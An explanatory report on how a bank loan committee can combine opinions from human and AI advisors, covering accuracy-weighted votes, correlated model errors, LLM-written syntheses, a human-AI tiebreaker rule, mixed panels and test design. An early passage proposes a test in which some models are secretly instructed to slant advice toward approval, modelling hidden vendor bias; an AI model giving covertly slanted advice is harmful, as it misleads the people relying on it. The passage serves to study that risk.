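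**The committee should keep a human advisor outside the panel.** A person who shares the committee's aims would satisfy the balance condition alone, with a weight of 1. But the guarantee also requires her to know what the models know, and a branch manager may not. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses this trade-off between an aligned advisor with imprecise information and a more biased one who knows more. Appointing a sceptic also has a drawback. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) found that an advisor who disagrees more with the decision-maker has more reason to gather information but reveals less of it. The manager should therefore work from the original file, have no stake in the loan, and record her view before she reads or talks to any of the models. None of these papers tested such a person alongside a panel of AI advisors.

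The bank could run that test itself on old applications with known outcomes. It would secretly instruct some models to favour approval, warn staff that some of the advice may be slanted, and compare panels with one slanted model to panels where every model is slanted. Half of the committees would also hear from the branch manager. Debate experiments are similar, but their judges know that each side is arguing for an assigned answer, while a vendor's slant may be hidden.

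## Combining the opinions and testing the result

The bank has to turn its advisors' opinions into one decision. It can count votes, average numbers, give more accurate advisors more weight, have an AI model write a synthesis, or let a person read everything and choose. Votes and simple averages don't require records of past performance, but they give good and mediocre advisors equal weight.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

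Suppose an advisor who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two advisors who are each right 70% of the time say "no". A majority vote gives "no". But if the three err independently, this pattern has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 8.1\%$ when "yes" is right and $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 4.9\%$ when "no" is right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "yes" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of being right.

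Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote. An advisor who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the side with the larger total wins.

| Advisor is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

Suppose a panel has one advisor who is right 90% of the time and three who are each right 70% of the time. The 90% advisor's weight (2.20) is greater than the combined weight of two 70% advisors (1.69) but less than that of all three (2.54). The weighted vote is right 91.0% of the time, compared with 90% for the best advisor alone and 84.7% for a plain vote with ties decided by a coin toss. Weighting therefore improves only slightly on the best advisor, but it prevents the weaker advisors from lowering the panel's accuracy as they do in a plain vote.

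*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) reports that Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule does better if the advisors err independently and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The second condition is easy to relax. If two thirds of applicants would repay, the committee adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the yes side before counting the votes.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two options, because wrong answers tend to differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives an advisor with accuracy $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{(K-1)p}{1-p}$, where $K$ is the number of options. If the committee is choosing among four interest rates, two 70% advisors who name the same rate (3.89) now outweigh one 90% advisor (3.30). The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Language models often choose the same wrong option,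 so the formula would overweight their agreement.

For numerical estimates, the best weights for independent advisors are proportional to one divided by the variance of each advisor's errors. If one analyst typically misses a default rate by 2 percentage points and another by 4, the first should get four times the weight. The weighted average then typically misses by about 1.8 points, while a plain average misses by about 2.2, which is worse than the better analyst alone. When the committee doesn't know who is more accurate, using the median limits the effect of one extreme estimate. The eight experts in the earlier Delphi example had a mean of 6.1% and a median of 5.5%. If the highest forecast had been 50% instead of 15%, the mean would have risen to 10.5% and the median would have stayed the same.

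### When the bank has to guess the accuracies

An advisor whose true accuracy is 80% will get between 13 and 19 of 20 past cases right in about 96% of tests. Getting 13 right gives a weight of 0.62, and getting 19 right gives 2.94, so luck alone can make one advisor count almost five times as much as an equally good colleague. An advisor with a perfect record gets an infinite weight and decides every vote.

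Berend and Kontorovich give a more cautious weight for an advisor who got $k$ of $m$ past cases right:

$$\ln\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

The cautious weight treats every level of accuracy as equally likely before the bank sees any cases. An advisor who was right in five out of five cases then gets a weight of 1.79, whereas the log-odds weight would be infinite. In simulations with five experts, Berend and Kontorovich also tried a simpler weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. The log-odds weight needed about 13 past cases per expert to outperform this simpler weight in one simulation and about 60 in another. The cautious weight was the best of the three throughout the second simulation, but that simulation favored it by drawing the experts' accuracies from the same distribution the weight assumes.

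Without records of past accuracy, people may judge an advisor by how often they agree with that advisor. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models groups whose members estimate experts' competence this way. If their errors are independent, a committee member who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions agrees with a 90% accurate expert on 66% of them and with a 70% accurate expert on 58%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. A member who shares an advisor's mistakes will also overrate that advisor.

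Weighting advisors by a wrong guess about their accuracy can be worse than not weighting them. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time but the bank believes one of them is right 90% of the time, it will always follow that advisor and be right on 70% of applications. A simple majority vote would be right on 78.4%.

### When the advisors share errors

Suppose the three 70% advisors are copies of one model and always give the same answer. When they disagree with the 90% advisor, the weights favour the copies and imply a 59% chance that they are right. The true chance is 21%, because the three copies together should count as one 70% advisor.

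Real AI models share some of their errors, and weighting their votes hasn't helped much. In Kohli's study of nine AI judges, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone scored 70.7%. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges were unstable, doing better than a plain vote on one dataset and worse on another.

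Removing a judge could help more than reweighting the votes. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and six of the nine possible removals helped. For a bank with a few hundred old cases, I would drop advisors who are clearly worse or who duplicate another, then count the remaining votes equally.

Advisors can also be more reliable in some cases than in others, and their confidence may show when to trust them. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes a method that uses confidence ratings to combine human and machine judgments. On a neuroscience forecasting task where language models beat human experts, adding a person to the models still improved accuracy, but only when the method used confidence. Among the debate judges described earlier, confidence weighting made little difference.

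### Writing a synthesis

A vote can't combine two reports on whether the bank should enter a new market, but a model can read both and write a third. The new report may also keep a correct point that only one advisor made. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to combine attempts in this way on problems with checkable answers, because a vote amplifies errors when only a minority of the attempts are right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines the points where the agents' reasoning diverges, so that an answer doesn't win just because many agents repeat it.

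*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combining several models' answers to 100 research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered separately, without web access. Grok 4.6 organised their claims, conflicts and sources into notes, and then a separate call to Grok wrote the final answer from only the question and the notes. An AI judge scored every answer against a detailed list of criteria.

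The synthesis scored 71.0, about six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and eight above Gemini. But it scored only 0.47 points above Claude Opus 5, with an interval from −0.69 to 1.61. It also took five model calls instead of one, and covered only 51.1% of the points that exactly one of the three models had made.

Writing notes first may not improve the answer. It scored 1.87 points higher than merging the three answers in a single call, but 1.69 points lower on an exploratory subset of 68 tasks where the recorded model versions matched. The notes are still useful to a committee because readers can use them to find where a point got lost.

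The best advisor isn't necessarily the best at combining other advisors' answers. In *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025), Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 8 points on a knowledge test when each answered alone, but Llama did better by 4 points when each combined other models' answers.

### Combining human and AI answers without giving advice

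All of these methods can include people as well as models. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for one AI and two people. The first person and the AI decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they don't, the second person decides. For a yes-or-no question with independent answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, but the second person decides only the disputed cases.

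*Beyond AI advice* compares this rule with showing people the AI's recommendation. The researchers reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrest, news headlines and online reviews. They worked out how the rule would have performed by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI.

The rule did better than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27). The next table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

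| | AI right, person wrong (21 of 100 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 of 100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's advice and reconsiders | 34% end up right | 80% end up right |
| Second person decides without seeing it | 71% end up right | 47% end up right |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. Using a second person instead produced nearly eight more correct decisions per 100 cases in the first column and about four fewer in the second.

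In a simplified model with independent errors, let $h$ be the accuracy of each person and $a$ that of the AI. Let $c$ be the chance that someone adopts right advice after starting out wrong, and $r$ the chance that someone rejects wrong advice after starting out right. The two procedures are then right with probability

$$\text{second person: } ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)ah$$

$$\text{advice: } ha + h(1-a)r + (1-h)ac$$

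The only difference is that $h$ replaces both $r$ and $c$. The second person judges only the case, not the advice. If loan officers are right 70% of the time and the model 75%, the second-person rule gives 80.5% accuracy. Advice gives 74.2%, slightly less than the model alone, if the officers respond to it as people did in these datasets.

The comparison somewhat favors the second-person rule, which used extra human work in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone. A bank could use the same extra hours for a second person who also sees the AI's recommendation, which might narrow the gap. Also, nobody in the original studies knew they might be settling a dispute, and knowing this could have changed how carefully they worked.

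The rule also does badly when the AI is much better than the people. Two officers who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, which equals the weight of a model that is right 84.5% of the time. If the model is better than that, letting the officers outvote it reduces accuracy. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the rule would be right on only 88.9% of applications.

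When the AI explained its advice, the second-person rule was better than AI advice in 11 of 16 conditions and about equal in two. It was worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone did barely better than chance. The tiebreaker should therefore be the most accurate person available. For the least accurate third of people, the rule beat AI advice by 17 points when someone from the top third broke ties, but was about one point worse when someone from the bottom third did.

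### Why mixed panels gain

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined open-ended diagnoses from physicians and language models. The study used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 answers from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform that two of the researchers co-founded. Five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

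Each physician or model submitted up to five ranked diagnoses. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Its points were then added across all sources. Suppose a physician ranks pneumonia first, one model bronchitis and another asthma, but all three rank pulmonary embolism second. If every weight is 1, pulmonary embolism wins with 1.5 points against 1 for each of the others.

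Panels that mixed physicians and models did better than individual physicians or models, and better than groups of only one kind. Adding one physician improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Weighting members by their accuracy usually helped, but mixed panels generally beat individual physicians and models even when all members had equal weight.

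Combining physicians with models helped because they made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did, so wrong answers were spread across more diagnoses while correct answers added up.

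Yes-or-no loan decisions lack this advantage, but a mixed panel can still make better decisions if people and models make mistakes on different applications. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* points out that, for the same reason, a slightly less accurate AI can be the better choice if it uses information the staff don't have.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined people's answers on a cancer diagnosis task into simulated committees. Without AI, a majority vote raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%. It would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been independent. People who had AI assistance were more accurate and their remaining errors were less alike, so AI advice doesn't always make people think alike.

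Zöller and colleagues tested the panel's answer but not what a physician would do with it. Their cases were written and selected partly for teaching, so the gains may be smaller in a clinic. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so physicians have fewer to correct.

### Leaving the choice with a person

A rule can only use the answers it receives. If the bank hears on the morning of the decision that the applicant's warehouse has burned down, the earlier votes are out of date. Someone also has to explain a refusal and answer for a bad loan. *Beyond AI advice* makes the same point about accountability and notes that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses.

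However, a person who is free to make the final decision can undo the panel's gains. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone. Berger argues in *AI advice or independent aggregation?* that advice also makes responsibility harder to trace, because it is less clear whether an error came from the person or the machine.

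The bank could let the rule decide by default but have a named person sign each decision. That person could override the rule only by writing down a fact that the advisors didn't have or an error in the file. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides help only if the rule would have been wrong in more than half of the cases people override. Since the rule is usually right, a vague feeling that something is off isn't enough reason to override it.

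### Four baselines for a test

A bank that wants to know whether its panel is worth the trouble should compare it with simpler alternatives.

| Compare the panel with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The best single advisor | Whether the other advisors add anything |
| The same advisor asked repeatedly, at equal cost | Whether different advisors help, or just more answers |
| A plain vote | Whether discussion, weights or a synthesis are worth their cost |
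| The decision-maker with one advisor | Whether people decide better |

Only the last comparison requires people to make new decisions. The bank can run the others on old applications, as long as the models don't have access to the outcomes.

It should choose the best advisor on one set of cases and test it on another. If nine models are all right 70% of the time and err independently, the luckiest will score about 77% on a test of 100 cases. Using that score as the baseline would make the panel look worse than it is. Leaving the baseline out would hide cases where the best advisor beats the panel, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

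A further problem with old loan applications is that the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A test on approved loans can show which bad loans a panel would have caught, but not which good customers the bank turned away. The bank could approve a small random sample of borderline refusals to find out, if it can afford the losses.

### What to record

For each case, the bank should record every advisor's first and final answer, the decision-maker's answer before and after advice, the outcome, the staff time in minutes and the cost of the models. It can use these records to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance.

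It should also calculate how often advice corrects wrong first answers and how often it overturns right ones, as in the comparison of debate with consultancy. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) calls these the *correction rate* and the *misleading rate*. For the officers in the example above whose first answers are right 70% of the time, advice would correct about 26% of wrong first answers and overturn 5% of right ones. Because right first answers are more common than wrong ones, the net gain is only about four correct decisions per 100.

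The same comparison should include costs. Suppose reading a file costs the bank $100 and a wrong decision costs $5,000 on average. Having a second officer read 40% of the files adds an average of $40 per application. If that prevents six wrong decisions per 100 applications, it saves an average of $300 per application, so the second reading is easily worthwhile.

### How many decisions a test needs

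To detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73% with the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), each arm of an experiment needs

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.73 \times 0.27}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}500$$

independent decisions. Most experiments with groups are far smaller. Thirty groups per arm that decide eight cases each produce 240 decisions per arm. If the true gain is three points, such a study has only an 11% chance of finding a significant improvement. It would also have to observe a gain of about eight points for the result to be significant, so a successful study would exaggerate the benefit more than two and a half times.

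Eight decisions by one group aren't independent either. If their correlation is 0.1, they count as 4.7 independent decisions under the formula for the effective number of advisors, and the experiment would need about 750 groups per arm. With 30 groups per arm and only one decision per group, the smallest rise the experiment could reliably detect is from 70% to about 96%.

A result that isn't significant therefore provides little evidence about small benefits. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier had 50 physicians with up to six cases each. That was enough to make a large benefit unlikely, but not enough to distinguish the trial's two-point gain from no gain.

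Running both procedures on the same cases reduces how many cases are needed. If a panel and a single model give different answers on 10% of applications, about 870 old cases are enough to detect a three-point difference. This works well for models, but people remember cases they have already judged, so a test of human decisions usually needs different people or different cases.

### Decisions with no answer to check

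When a committee divides money among charities, no later event will show which split was right, so members' opinions on the split can't be weighted by accuracy. Giving one member more weight is then a judgement about who should have more say. The committee can still check whether the facts it used were true, whether it answered the strongest objection, and whether its forecasts, such as how many people a charity would reach, came true.

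It can also test consistency by giving two similar committees the same file, or by showing one committee the options in a different order. Large differences in the results suggest that the procedure is adding noise. Independent readers can rate the written reasons without knowing which procedure produced them. These measures can expose a bad process, but even a perfectly consistent committee can have poor priorities. Satisfaction and confidence are weaker evidence, since in several of the experiments above they rose when decisions didn't improve.

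### One loan from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker asks the bank for $60,000. Ana, Ben and Carla sit on the committee. Each is right about 70% of the time, and Ben has a slightly better record than the other two.

1. *Choosing the advisors.* Before introducing the procedure, the bank tested four models on 900 old applications. The best was right 75% of the time, and a vote of three was no better. The bank keeps only the best one, because the others would cost money without correcting its mistakes. It also checks that the vendor earns nothing from approvals.
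2. *Completing the file.* Software merges everyone's notes into one list, and each contributor confirms that nothing is missing. The branch manager's note mentions that the applicant's main customer has just renewed its contract. This comes first because separate opinions are of little use if everyone lacks the same fact.
3. *Answering separately.* Ana reads the file and records a no, because of two late payments. The model receives the same file, but not Ana's answer, and recommends yes with page references. Neither can copy the other, and the bank now has a clean record of both.
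4. *Combining the answers.* If Ana and the model had agreed, their answer would have stood. Since they differ, Ben reads the file without seeing either opinion and says yes, so the result is to approve. Ben breaks ties because he has the best record. The votes count equally because the model's weight of 1.10 is less than the combined weight of Ana and Ben, so accuracy weights couldn't change the outcome.
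5. *Deciding whether to discuss.* The bank holds a meeting only for loans above $250,000. There, an AI advocate raises two or three objections if everyone agrees, and the two sides argue from the file if they don't. For $60,000 the committee skips the meeting, because the possible gain doesn't justify three people's time.
6. *Signing.* Carla hasn't voted. She checks whether anything has happened since the others read the file, finds nothing, and signs. She may override the result only for a written reason of that kind, which keeps one person answerable without reopening every case.
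7. *Checking the results.* The bank stores all the answers, the time spent and eventually the repayment record. A random fifth of applications go to an officer who sees the model's advice in the ordinary way, because the bank can't reconstruct that comparison from independent answers.

If everyone errs independently, steps 3 and 4 make the right decision on 80.5% of applications, and officers read an average of 1.4 files per application. A vote of all three members without the model would be right on 78.4% and take three readings per application. Shared errors will reduce the 80.5% figure, so the bank should decide in advance what would make it stop using the procedure. With a few hundred applications a year, it can't wait for proof of a three-point gain over ordinary advice. But it can use the stored answers to compare the procedure with the model alone on the same loans. If the procedure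 isn't ahead after two or three years, the bank should go back to something simpler.
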